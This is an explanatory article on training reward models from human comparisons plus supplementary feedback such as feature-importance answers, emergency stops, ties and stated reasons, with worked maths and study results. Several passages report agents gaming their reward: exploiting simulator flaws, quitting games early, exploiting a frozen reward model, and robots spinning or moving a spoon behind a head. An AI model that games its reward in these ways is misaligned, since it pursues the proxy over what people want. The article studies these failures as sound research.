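# Combining a main type of human feedback with cheap supplementary feedback when training reward models

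## Reward models, comparisons and the two kinds of feedback

A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour or text. Engineers use it as the objective when they train an agent or a language model to act as people want. Most reward models learn from one main kind of human feedback, usually a person's choice of the better of two options. These choices are easy to make but carry little information, so researchers have tried adding other signals, such as which feature decided the choice, which part of an image mattered, when a person pressed a stop button, or how long they took to answer. These signals normally contain too little information to train a reward model by themselves, but they can improve one that already learns from comparisons.

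### Learning a reward from people

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward function, which scores its actions. For a video game, the reward can be the points on the screen. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as tasks where it is unclear how to build a reward function from a robot's sensor readings. A rough reward function often leads to unintended behaviour, because the agent maximises the function as written. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that exploited flaws in a simulator and agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards.

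A person could demonstrate the task instead, but this is hard if the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human's. Scoring every action by hand would take far too much human time, since training can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues asked people to judge a small sample of the behaviour and trained a neural network to predict how they would judge the rest.

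Their system runs three processes at once. In the first, the agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts. In the second, the system picks pairs of short clips from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to a person, who chooses the better clip, calls the two equal, or declines to compare them. The third process refits the reward model to all the answers collected and passes the new version back to the agent.

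The clips lasted one to two seconds. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then took three to five seconds to compare an average pair, so the experiments with real people needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Their comparisons covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Collecting comparisons throughout training also mattered, because an agent that trains against a frozen reward model can find and exploit the model's mistakes.

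Language models are trained in a similar way. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard sequence: the model learns to imitate expert answers, developers fit a reward model to preferences, and the language model is then trained by reinforcement learning against that reward model. In the paper's example, a student asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. One answer drafts an apology with a new deadline. The other advises, "Just say you were busy and didn't have time." A labeller prefers the apology, so the reward model should learn to score it higher. The reward model is usually a language model with a small added output layer, which converts the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer into a single score.

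Reward models no longer dominate this kind of training as they did in early 2023. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places them in preference fine-tuning, a stage alongside instruction tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Preference fine-tuning deals mostly with style and other subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

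### From choices to scores

A comparison yields a choice, and the agent needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of two options, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

For a video clip, Christiano and colleagues take R to be the sum of the predicted rewards over all its steps. One way to derive the logistic formula is to assume that a person perceives each option's reward with some random error and picks the option whose reward seems higher. The formula follows exactly if the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve.

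Training means adjusting the reward model until the answers people gave look probable. For each comparison the cross-entropy loss is

loss = −log P(the option the person chose),

and the training procedure minimises its sum or average over the data. Suppose the model currently gives clip A a reward of 2 and clip B a reward of 1. The formula then puts the chance of choosing A at 0.73. If the person does choose A, the loss is 0.31. If the person chooses B, it is 1.31, and the correction is larger too: the force with which a comparison pushes the two scores apart is one minus the probability of the observed answer, here 0.27 for the expected choice and 0.73 for the surprising one. When a person calls the clips equal, Christiano and colleagues count half a vote for each, which pulls the scores together.

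The formula depends only on the difference between the rewards. Clips scored at 102 and 101 give the same 0.73, so comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scale. The formula also implies that people almost never err when one option is much better, but tired or distracted labellers sometimes do. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This lowers the predicted probability in the example to 0.71 and caps any prediction at 0.95, however large the difference in rewards.

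### Linear rewards, Bayes' rule and β

A neural network can represent very complicated rewards, but a simpler form is easier to reason about. If a designer can list the relevant features beforehand, such as a car's speed and its distance to other cars, the reward can be a weighted sum of them:

R(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + w_dφ_d(ξ).

Here ξ is a trajectory (a record of what the agent did), each φ measures one feature of it, and the weights w must be learned from the person's answers. The weakness of this approach is that no setting of the weights will be right if the list of features omits one that the person cares about.

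*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes comparisons geometrically for a linear reward, treating each possible set of weights as a point in space. An error-free choice between two trajectories rules out all the points on one side of a flat boundary through that space. In the paper's example, one path to a goal crosses a rug and another goes around it. Choosing the path around the rug rules out the rewards under which walking on the rug is good. It doesn't reduce uncertainty about the value of reaching the goal, because both paths end there.

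Real choices contain errors, so it is safer to lower the probability of a candidate reward than to discard it. Bayes' rule does this:

P(R | answer) ∝ P(answer | R) · P(R).

P(R) is the probability of a candidate reward before the person answers. P(answer | R), the likelihood, is the chance that a person with that reward would have given the answer. Rescaling the left-hand side so that the candidates' probabilities add up to one gives the posterior.

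A car might have two candidate rewards, one that counts only distance and one that counts only speed, each with a weight of 1. Both start at a probability of 0.5. In clip A the car keeps one unit more distance, and in clip B it drives one unit faster. The person picks A. Someone who cares only about distance would pick A with probability 0.73, and someone who cares only about speed would pick it with probability 0.27, so the posterior becomes 0.73 for the distance candidate and 0.27 for the speed candidate. A second, identical answer would raise the distance candidate to about 0.88.

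How far one answer should move the posterior depends on how reliable the person is. The rationality coefficient β expresses this by multiplying the reward difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B)))).

When β is 0, the person chooses at random and the posterior in the car example stays at 0.5. It rises to 0.73 when β is 1, as above, and to 0.95 when β is 3. As β goes to infinity, the person stops making errors and each answer becomes a hard boundary, as in the rug example. Comparisons alone cannot determine β, because doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Kaufmann and colleagues note that estimating β requires a calibration reward, a task where the experimenter already knows what the person is aiming for.

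Bayes' rule is practical when there are only a few weights. For a neural network, the full posterior is usually impractical to compute, so researchers either approximate it or minimise the cross-entropy loss to find the single reward that best fits the answers.

### Primary, supplementary and representation feedback

Comparisons are one of many ways people can convey what they want. Kaufmann and colleagues sort the interactive ones into eleven classes. Seven are primary, meaning that a reward model can learn from any one of them alone. Two are supplementary, and the last two help to learn a representation, which is a useful set of features on which to build the reward.

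| Group | Class | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Critique | Judges a single piece of behaviour, for example as good or bad |
| Primary | Comparisons | Picks the better of two options, or ranks several |
| Primary | Inter-temporal feedback | Marks where things get better or worse within one recording |
| Primary | Proxy rewards | Supplies or adjusts a rough reward function |
| Primary | Social behaviour | Reacts with facial expressions or gestures |
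| Primary | Improvements | Corrects the behaviour afterwards, or steps in during it |
| Primary | Natural language | Describes in words what is right or wrong |
| Supplementary | Emergency stops | Halts the agent partway through |
| Supplementary | Importance | States or marks what mattered to the objective |
| Representation | Feature traces | Demonstrates behaviour along which one feature steadily rises or falls |
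| Representation | Similarity queries | Decides which of two trajectories is more like a third |

The last two groups are similar. A feature trace might show a robot arm moving steadily away from a laptop, and the system can learn to measure distance to the laptop from this. It needs other feedback to learn whether that distance is good or bad, and Kaufmann and colleagues describe feature traces as purely supplementary. The groups differ mainly in timing and purpose, since representation feedback shapes the features before reward learning starts.

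The two classes of feedback are supplementary for different reasons. Importance feedback depends on a base task. "The distance to the other car mattered" explains a judgment about two clips, but without that judgment it doesn't establish which clip was better, however many such answers are collected. An emergency stop does contain a preference, since the person would rather have the agent halt than carry on. But stops are infrequent, and each one conveys little because it doesn't show what the agent should have done instead.

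The table doesn't include response time. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) classifies "thinking time" as "meta-level feedback". This is information about the circumstances of an answer, such as how much the person knows, and it can't be translated directly into a reward.

### Two meanings of "side effect"

Kaufmann and colleagues write that a person gives an emergency stop implicitly, "as a side-effect of regular interaction". Someone who hits the button wants to prevent an accident, not to teach the agent. Jeon and colleagues similarly describe information that people "leak". People give importance answers deliberately, so those answers are not side effects.

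AI safety researchers more often use "side effect" in a different sense. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a negative side effect is a disturbance that an agent causes in its surroundings while pursuing its goal. The stock example, repeated in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) connects such damage to agents' models, which inevitably ignore some aspects of the world. Both senses can apply to a single event. If the owner stops the robot just before it reaches the vase, the broken vase would have been a side effect of the robot's cleaning, and the information about vases is a side effect of the owner's intervention. Below, "side-effect signals" always refers to the information.

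### When a signal is enough by itself

Whether a signal is enough on its own depends on the task and on how much of the signal is available. *LaND* (2020) trained a robot to navigate pavements using disengagements, the moments when a human monitor switched off the robot's autonomy. A neural network learned to predict which actions lead to a disengagement, and the robot planned routes that avoided them. It coped with parked bicycles, dense foliage and sun glare, and outperformed the imitation learning and reinforcement learning methods it was compared with. It helped that developers accumulate many disengagements anyway when they test such robots, and that the task is mostly to keep out of trouble. Disengagements would be much less useful for a household robot learning which of two harmless ways of folding shirts its owner prefers.

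Metz and colleagues avoid a fixed division for a similar reason. Their taxonomy records whether a signal is the only source of reward information in a given application or one of several, and the same type can appear in both roles. For example, an agent may learn from numerical ratings alone, or the ratings may supplement other feedback. Like Kaufmann and colleagues, they treat remarks on features as complementary to other feedback.

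Adding a supplementary signal also differs from mixing two primary ones. Demonstrations are a primary signal, since a reward model can learn from them alone, and they are missing from the table only because the survey restricts itself to interactive feedback. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combined them with comparisons. The agent first imitated an expert, then improved on the imitation using a reward model trained on both kinds of data, including in games that require a lot of exploration, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. When either source could train a reward model alone, the problem is how to divide a person's effort between them. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the better choice early on, when little was known about the reward, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning it.

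## Why feedback that cannot train a reward model alone can still improve one

Feedback can be insufficient to train a reward model alone for two reasons. Structurally insufficient feedback lacks necessary information, usually about which of two options is better, so collecting more of it doesn't help. Statistically insufficient feedback contains the necessary information but is rare or one-sided, which a larger, more varied collection can make up for. Either kind can still add something that comparisons lack.

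### Structural insufficiency

Some answers depend only on how large the reward difference between two options is, whichever option is ahead. Response time works this way in simple models, where people answer quickly whenever one option is much better. Take any candidate reward R and its exact negative −R, which penalises everything that R rewards. The difference between A and B has the same size under both, so both give the observed answers the same likelihood. When we divide Bayes' rule for R by Bayes' rule for −R, the likelihoods cancel:

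P(R | answers) / P(−R | answers) = P(R) / P(−R).

If the two candidates start out equally probable, they remain equally probable after a million answers. An agent that adopted one would have a 50% chance of pursuing the opposite of what the person wants.

Importance answers are even more ambiguous. An answer such as "speed mattered most" depends on the sizes of the features' contributions to the reward difference, and flipping the sign of any single weight leaves those sizes unchanged. With F features, importance answers therefore fit all 2^F patterns of signs equally well. Answers about the size of the total difference are less ambiguous, because contributions with opposite signs partly cancel, which reveals how the signs relate to each other. Enough such answers leave only R and −R, and one comparison can decide between those.

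The argument depends on how the designer models the answer. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, asked people which feature was most responsible for a preference. Their main formula uses the signed weight, so it treats a feature with a large negative weight as an unlikely answer, and answers therefore give information about direction. When they estimate how reliable people are, they use absolute values instead, so the answers no longer indicate direction. The absolute version seems to fit the question better, since someone who hates speeding would presumably name speed if one car drove much faster. The wording of the answer also matters, because "because it was faster" gives a direction as well as a feature, while "speed" alone doesn't.

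### Statistical insufficiency

Emergency stops do contain a direction, but Jeon and colleagues call them "a very sparse signal". One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. If a person stops 1 episode in 100, the record of stops contains at most 0.08 bits per episode, while a comparison can contain up to 1 bit. Stops are also one-sided, since they happen only when behaviour looks bad enough to halt.

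### An example with eight candidates

Suppose there are two features and eight equally likely pairs of weights, (±2, ±1) and (±1, ±2). The person makes no errors. In the first pair of options, A exceeds B by 1 on both features, so A's reward minus B's is the sum of the two weights.

| Weights | A's lead over B | Better option | Feature that mattered more |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 3 | A | 1 |
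| (2, −1) | 1 | A | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | A | 2 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | A | 2 |
| (1, −2) | −1 | B | 2 |
| (−2, 1) | −1 | B | 1 |
| (−1, −2) | −3 | B | 2 |
| (−2, −1) | −3 | B | 1 |

The answer "A is better" leaves four candidates. "Feature 1 mattered more" by itself also leaves four: (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). But the exact negative of each candidate is also in this second set, so for any new pair, equal numbers of candidates score each option higher, and the set can't be used to predict the choice.

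Together, the two answers leave only (2, 1) and (2, −1). One more comparison, between options that differ only in feature 2, shows which is correct.

Comparisons alone need three pairs, because an error-free choice can at best halve the eight candidates. The second pair could be one where A leads by 1 on feature 1 and trails by 1 on feature 2. This comparison divides the four candidates left after the first choice the same way the importance answer did. Both methods therefore use three answers, but the importance question reduces the number of pairs shown from three to two. This helps if people spend most of their time looking at the options.

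### How much the extra answer adds

Write r for the reward, c for the choice and f for the supplementary answer. I(r; c) is the information gain about the reward from the choice, in bits. The gain from both answers splits into two parts:

I(r; c, f) = I(r; c) + I(r; f | c).

The second term is the information f adds once the choice is known. In the example, each term is 1 bit, and the last comparison provides the third bit needed to identify one candidate out of eight.

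The second term can be large even when f alone can't be used to rank any options, because f may contain plenty of information about the sizes of the weights. An agent can't use this information while every candidate has an equally probable opposite. Once the choice rules out the opposites, the sizes affect which options the reward model prefers.

A further assumption makes this more exact. Basu and colleagues treat the choice and the feature answer as independent once the reward is fixed, so that a person can misjudge the comparison and still name the right feature. It follows that

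I(r; f | c) = I(r; f) − I(c; f).

The comparison therefore adds no information to the feature answer and can only make the information already in it usable. If f carries no information about which option wins, I(c; f) is zero, so f repeats nothing the choice has already revealed. By contrast, much of a second comparison's content may be redundant if it resembles the first.

With F features, an importance answer has F possible values and can carry up to log₂ F bits. The driving task that Basu and colleagues used had seven features, so the maximum was 2.8 bits. With more than two features, the maximum exceeds one bit, so importance answers can reduce the number of answers needed as well as the number of pairs. An answer reaches this maximum only if every feature is equally likely to be chosen and people make no errors. If safety decides nearly every judgment about driving, the answer "safety"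 is predictable and adds little information.

### When the signs are already known

Sometimes a designer knows beforehand which direction is good for every feature. Importance answers alone could then fix the relative weights. Suppose both weights in a two-feature problem are positive, and the options differ by d₁ on feature 1 and d₂ on feature 2, ignoring signs. "Feature 1 mattered more" now means

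w₁d₁ > w₂d₂, and therefore w₁/w₂ > d₂/d₁.

Each answer bounds the ratio of feature 1's weight to feature 2's. If the differences are equal and the person names feature 1, the ratio is above 1. If feature 2's difference is then three times as large and the person names feature 2, the ratio is below 3. A pair with d₂/d₁ = 2 cuts that range in half, and further pairs can narrow it as far as the designer likes. With F features, there are F − 1 ratios to find. The overall scale of the weights stays unknown, but it doesn't affect which option wins. In the eight-candidate example, knowing that both signs are positive leaves (2, 1) and (1, 2), and one importance answer is enough to distinguish them.

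Whether a signal is structurally insufficient therefore depends on what the designer already knows as well as on the signal. Some signs are easy to determine, since hardly anyone wants more collisions. Others vary between people, as with speed, or change partway through a task. For example, a feeding robot should move its spoon towards a person's mouth, but not past it.

### What comparisons leave open

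Comparisons can train a reward model, but they leave out some information, such as the strength of a preference. An error-free choice is the same whether A is slightly better or far better. If people do make errors, strength affects how often they choose A, but someone who chooses A 73% of the time and someone who chooses it 95% of the time will usually give the same answer when asked once. Repeated answers to the same pair would show the difference, but preference datasets rarely include them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, observe that often at most one person scores each pair of responses. The reward model must then infer preference strength from other pairs or from another signal, such as response time.

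Comparisons also don't determine how a reward model behaves in situations they don't cover. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the learned reward as "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data". If every rejected answer in a dataset is obviously bad, the reward model may learn about format or when to refuse, but nothing about subtle differences in truthfulness.

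The third gap is causation. When two features always occur together, comparisons cannot show which one people care about. Telling them apart requires what Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call "latent positivity", which means that every combination of the relevant features must have some chance of appearing in the data. Complete answers, for example, tend to be long, so a dataset may contain few that are both complete and concise. The features must also capture everything that affects the reward, and there must be no hidden user trait that influences both the prompts users write and the answers they prefer. Medical expertise is one such trait, since experts ask more specialised questions and also like more technical answers.

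### Causal confusion in simulated robots

Causal confusion occurs when a reward model rewards something that merely accompanies good behaviour. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) were the first to study this systematically in learning from comparisons. Their simulated robots had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm, and each task had a known true reward.

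The trajectories came from an expert agent with between 0% and 100% of its actions replaced by random ones, so their quality varied. Pairs of these trajectories were labelled using the true reward, so the main experiments had no human errors. A neural network learned a reward from up to 52,326 pairs, and a new agent trained on this learned reward for a million steps. Another agent trained on the true reward for comparison.

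| Task | Reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reward models did well on unseen pairs from the same source, but agents trained with them still performed poorly. Weak reinforcement learning did not cause this, because the learned reward scored the failing agent above the successful one on all three tasks (277 to 124 in the feeding task).

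The errors came from patterns in the data. In the reaching data, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward, so the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. In the feeding data, nearly all the spoons approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favor moving the spoon backwards through that space rather than keeping it close to the mouth, so the robot tried to move the spoon behind the person's head.

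More data helped some tasks much more than others. Increasing the number of pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised success from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in reaching and from 0% to 1% in scratching. On a running task, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward roughly matched the true one with 7,140 pairs. In a preliminary test, collecting new comparisons during training over 50 rounds still produced poor agents.

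Tien and colleagues also varied the reward model's inputs. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint angles greatly improved the reaching robot. It didn't help with feeding, where the main error involved a relevant feature, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. In a separate feeding experiment, they hid information about the food, and success fell from 97% to 4% because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. The scratching robot improved sharply when they added an input that recorded whether a proper scratch had happened, although the network could in principle have computed this from its other inputs.

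These results suggest why importance answers could be useful, and Tien and colleagues propose asking people which features are causal. The results also suggest a limit, because in the feeding task the answer "the spoon's position mattered" would have been true but wouldn't have corrected the mistake about direction.

### Correlated features in language data

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found a similar but milder problem with text. They took scores for truthfulness and instruction-following from UltraFeedback, a dataset of language model answers, and defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They built training sets with different correlations between the two scores and tested each reward model on data where the correlation was negative.

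| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the third row is close to ordinary conditions. A test on similar data would hardly reveal the problem, because accuracy in the middle column falls by less than two points. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute the losses to a shortage of informative examples. Unlimited data would in principle be enough to separate the two features, as long as they aren't perfectly correlated.

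Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The language model's own probabilities act as an implicit reward, and the loss has the same logistic form. Their theorem concerns spurious features, which go with the preferred answers in training but don't make them better. For a linear model with small reward differences, training settles where

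Σθ = kμ.

Here θ is the change in the weights, μ is the average feature difference between winners and losers, Σ contains the average products of those differences, and k is a positive constant. Spurious features can gain weight in two ways. If winners are longer on average, length predicts the winner directly. If length is correlated with quality, length can receive some of the weight that belongs to quality. Moya and colleagues prove that the spurious weights are "generically" nonzero, even with unlimited data.

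That word allows for an exception. If people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts and the reward differences are small, μ is proportional to Σθ*, where θ* contains the true weights. The solution θ is then proportional to θ*, and the two effects cancel, leaving no weight on the spurious features. This fits Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's more hopeful view. However, real choices are unlikely to follow the model so exactly, and the experiments with neural networks support the more pessimistic view. In *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post by the theorem's discoverers, accuracy with reversed correlations stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 128,000.

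### Ties and stated reasons

Moya and colleagues address this by adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features, and labeling the winner of each tie at random. If the model scores the longer answer higher, a label that disagrees raises the loss more than a label that agrees lowers it, so training pushes the two scores together. The relevant features are equal within each pair, so this reduces only the model's reliance on the spurious ones.

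Ties alone also cannot train a reward model, however many there are. Two answers that are equal under R are also equal under −R, so a model trained only on ties could not learn whether better answers should get higher or lower rewards. But a tie constrains a linear reward more tightly than an error-free choice does, because it puts the weights on a flat boundary, while the choice only puts them on one side of it.

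In one experiment, a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, learned to recommend hotels. Price, star rating, amenities and distance to a convention centre determined which hotel was better. But in the training data, irrelevant details such as the street number had a correlation of 0.99 with the true value. Ties made up 30% of the datasets to which they were added.

| Training data | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, no correlation | Accuracy, reversed correlation |
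|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in spurious features | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ greatly in spurious features | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models trained with ties also had more data in total, but this can't explain the ten-point gap between the two kinds of tie, since both models saw the same number of examples. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) later showed why some ties help more than others. A tie has no effect if the model already gives both answers the same score, so choosing ties whose answers the model scores very differently achieves a similar improvement with fewer ties.

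Ties also have drawbacks. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, found that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made translation and summarisation worse, and that the decline disappeared when the formula gave ties their own probability. Someone also has to judge that two answers are equally good. If the judge mistakes answers that look good for answers that are good, the ties will contain the same mistake.

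Giving the reason for a preference can also improve a reward model. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, simulated a robot arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red during training, and the test swapped the colours. A reward model trained on comparisons from this task alone scored 54% on the swapped pairs, little better than guessing. Adding comparisons from a placing task, where the larger cube was blue, raised this to 60%. Adding the reason "the cube is larger" to each comparison raised it to 82%.

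Accuracy depends heavily on how the reason is used in training. The method splits the model's internal representation of a trajectory into a part that matches the reason and a remainder. The matching part has to account for the choice, and the remainder has to give both trajectories the same score. This second requirement treats the trajectories as tied on everything the person didn't mention. Without it, average accuracy on the swapped tests fell from 87% to 73%. A simpler method kept the ordinary training on comparisons and added a second score for how well each trajectory matched the reason, training that score to be higher for the chosen trajectory. It reached only 62% on picking.

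Reasons still helped when only a quarter of the comparisons had them, with accuracy at 78% on the swapped picking test. The model with reasons also gained more from additional comparisons, improving to 91% as the dataset grew from 200 comparisons per task to 2,000, while the model without reasons soon stopped improving. On a pulling task in the four-task version, however, accuracy was 86% with reasons and 91% with comparisons alone. A program generated all the choices and reasons in these cube experiments, and every reason it gave was true.

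## Asking which features or parts mattered

When real people say which features or parts mattered, their answers are less tidy than the program-written reasons in the cube experiments of Hwang and colleagues. People can name a feature from a list, compare two options one feature at a time, mark part of an image, highlight a passage or write a sentence of explanation. Each format needs its own method for including it in training, and an unsuitable method can waste the extra information or even make the reward model worse.

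### Naming the feature behind a choice

Basu and colleagues introduced feature questions to reward learning from comparisons, although earlier systems had used similar questions to train classifiers. A person watched two simulated drives and chose the better one. The system then asked which feature was most responsible for the difference in preference. For a linear reward with weights w, the formula for the answer is

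P(f | w) = exp(β_f · w_f · |d_f|) / Σᵢ exp(β_f · wᵢ · |dᵢ|).

Here d_f is the difference between the two drives on feature f, and the sum runs over all features. The coefficient β_f measures how reliably people name the right feature, and it can differ from the β for their choices.

Under the independence assumption described earlier, the likelihoods of the choice c and the feature answer simply multiply:

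P(c, f | w) = P(c | w) · P(f | w).

This formula for P(f | w) is the signed version mentioned earlier. Basu and colleagues estimated β_f with the version that takes the absolute value of the whole product.

Suppose a person is equally likely to like speed (a weight of 2) or dislike it (a weight of −2), and gives distance to the car ahead a weight of 1. Drive A is one unit faster than drive B and one unit closer to the car ahead. The person picks B and says that speed mattered most, so they very probably dislike speed. With both coefficients set to 1, the posterior depends on how the formula scores each feature.

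| Score for each feature | Probability that the person dislikes speed |
|---|---|
| None (choice only) | 0.78 |
| Signed weight times size of difference | 0.19 |
| Absolute value of weight times difference | 0.78 |
| Contribution in favour of the chosen drive | 0.98 |

With signed weights, the answer "speed" is about 15 times more likely to come from someone who likes speed, so it outweighs the evidence from the choice and leads to the wrong conclusion. With absolute values, the answer doesn't affect the sign of the weight but would still help determine its size. In the last row, the independence assumption is dropped and the question is which feature did most to favour B. Basu and colleagues mention a version of this kind as an alternative, and Hwang and colleagues later used a formula like this to generate reasons for some of their simulated tasks.

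The signed formula is safe when more of every feature is better. The driving task didn't quite meet this condition, because one of its seven features was closeness to the edge of the road, which most people presumably want less of. The others covered position in the lane, alignment with the road, distance to other cars, speed, use of the right-hand lane and reversing.

### Choosing which drives to show

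The system picked each pair of drives by "volume removed", a measure of how much probability an answer takes away from the candidate rewards. Before the person answers, the expected volume removed works out as

1 − Σₐ P(a)²,

where a runs over the possible answers. The measure is highest when all the answers are equally probable. A comparison has two answers, so its maximum is 0.5. Adding a choice among seven features makes 14 combined answers and raises the maximum to 0.93.

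This measure can also be high when answers are unpredictable because the person is guessing. Under the formulas above, two identical drives would reach the maximum of 0.93, even though nobody could learn anything from the answer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by using information gain, which subtracts the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the reward were already known. The paper also uses "feature query" for a different kind of question, in which the person sets the weights of a few features while the system fixes the others.

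### Simulated drivers and real ones

Basu and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people with 20 different true rewards, asking each up to 40 questions from a pool of 7,000. When the simulated people made no errors, feature questions improved all four measures of accuracy. The clearest improvement was in the probability assigned to the true weights. It was much less certain that the single best guess moved closer to those weights (p = 0.02). The feature answers therefore seem to have raised the system's confidence in the right reward more than they changed its best guess.

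To make the simulations realistic, the researchers ran a pilot with a few people and estimated how reliably they answered. The fitted reliability parameter β for choices was 1.6 when people only compared drives and 5.65 when they also answered feature questions. Having to explain their choices may have made people compare more carefully, and they tended to agree that the feature questions helped. But the two methods also showed them different pairs. With feature questions, the system favoured pairs of drives that were similar overall and differed on only a few features, which are probably easier to compare.

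The definition of β can exaggerate such a difference, because β measures reliability relative to the gap in reward. Someone who chooses correctly 95% of the time gets a β of 1.5 if the options differ by 2 units of reward, and a β of 5.9 if they differ by only 0.5. Pairs with small but obvious differences in reward would therefore raise the fitted β even if people's accuracy stayed the same.

The simulations with noisy answers included this difference in reliability, so their results partly reflect easier or more careful comparisons. Another simulation isolates the effect of the feature answers better, because it kept the choices free of errors and varied only the reliability of the feature answers. When the feature answers were random, performance was the same as with comparisons alone, and it rose to the level of an error-free person as the answers became more reliable. Underestimating people's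 reliability did little harm, since a β_f of 2.5 worked well although the pilot estimate was 3.8.

Some pairs have no clear deciding feature, so the researchers also let simulated people answer "I don't know", in which case the system used only their choice between the pair. A simulated person gives this answer when all seven features are about equally likely answers. Allowing it raised the probability the system assigned to weights close to the true ones from 0.6 to 0.8 after 40 questions, averaged over 100 runs with one true reward.

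Basu and colleagues then had the system account for possible skips when it selected pairs. This should have helped it avoid wasted questions, but the same probability fell to 0.23, about the level reached without feature questions. They suspected that volume removed works badly with this model of skipping, but they didn't establish the cause.

The study with real people had ten participants, all students with at least a year of driving experience. Each answered 20 questions of each type and could skip feature questions. The researchers then trained one car on each participant's plain comparisons and another on the richer answers, and showed the participant how both would drive in ten new situations. Participants chose the car trained on richer answers 74% of the time and rated it higher for matching what they wanted and for balancing safety with efficiency. The evidence is encouraging but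 limited, because each person's ten choices compared the same two learned rewards.

### Comparing one feature at a time

Asking people only for the most important feature doesn't reveal which value of that feature they prefer, or what they think of the other features. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked for more detail. In their main task, people helped a forager by choosing the better of two mushrooms and then comparing them feature by feature, for example by saying which mushroom's colour they preferred.

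Feature comparisons give directions but not trade-offs. If someone prefers A's colour and B's smell, those two answers don't show which mushroom is better overall. The choice between whole mushrooms supplies the missing trade-off. Peng and colleagues trained on both kinds of answer together:

loss = (1 − m) · loss on whole mushrooms + m · loss on single features.

Both parts of the loss are cross-entropy losses based on the Bradley–Terry model. The mixing weight m sets how much the feature comparisons count, and 0.5 consistently worked best. The reward must be expressible as a sum of feature scores, which fails if, for instance, someone prefers footballs to basketballs but has no separate preferences about size, colour or bounce.

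The researchers also asked people to describe which features mattered, and assumed that any feature a person left out was irrelevant to that choice. This let them create new training pairs without further human input. For example, a person might prefer a mushroom with feature values (0, 1) to one with (10, 2) because of the first feature. Swapping the values of the second feature gives (0, 2) and (10, 1), and the first mushroom is still labelled as the preferred one. If someone mentions only one of six features, swapping different combinations of the other five can create up to 31 extra pairs.

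For a linear reward, each swap imposes a condition on the weights. Let M be the amount by which the mentioned features favour the chosen option, and U the corresponding amount for the others. The original choice implies M + U > 0. Swapping all the unmentioned features reverses U, so the new pair implies M − U > 0. Together they require

M > |U|.

Using every combination of swaps requires M to exceed the sum of the absolute values of all the unmentioned contributions. This is a stronger condition than the mentioned feature mattering most. Suppose the mentioned feature contributes 3 and two unmentioned features contribute 2 each, all in favour of the same mushroom. After both unmentioned features are swapped, the person would prefer the other mushroom by 1, so the new label would be wrong.

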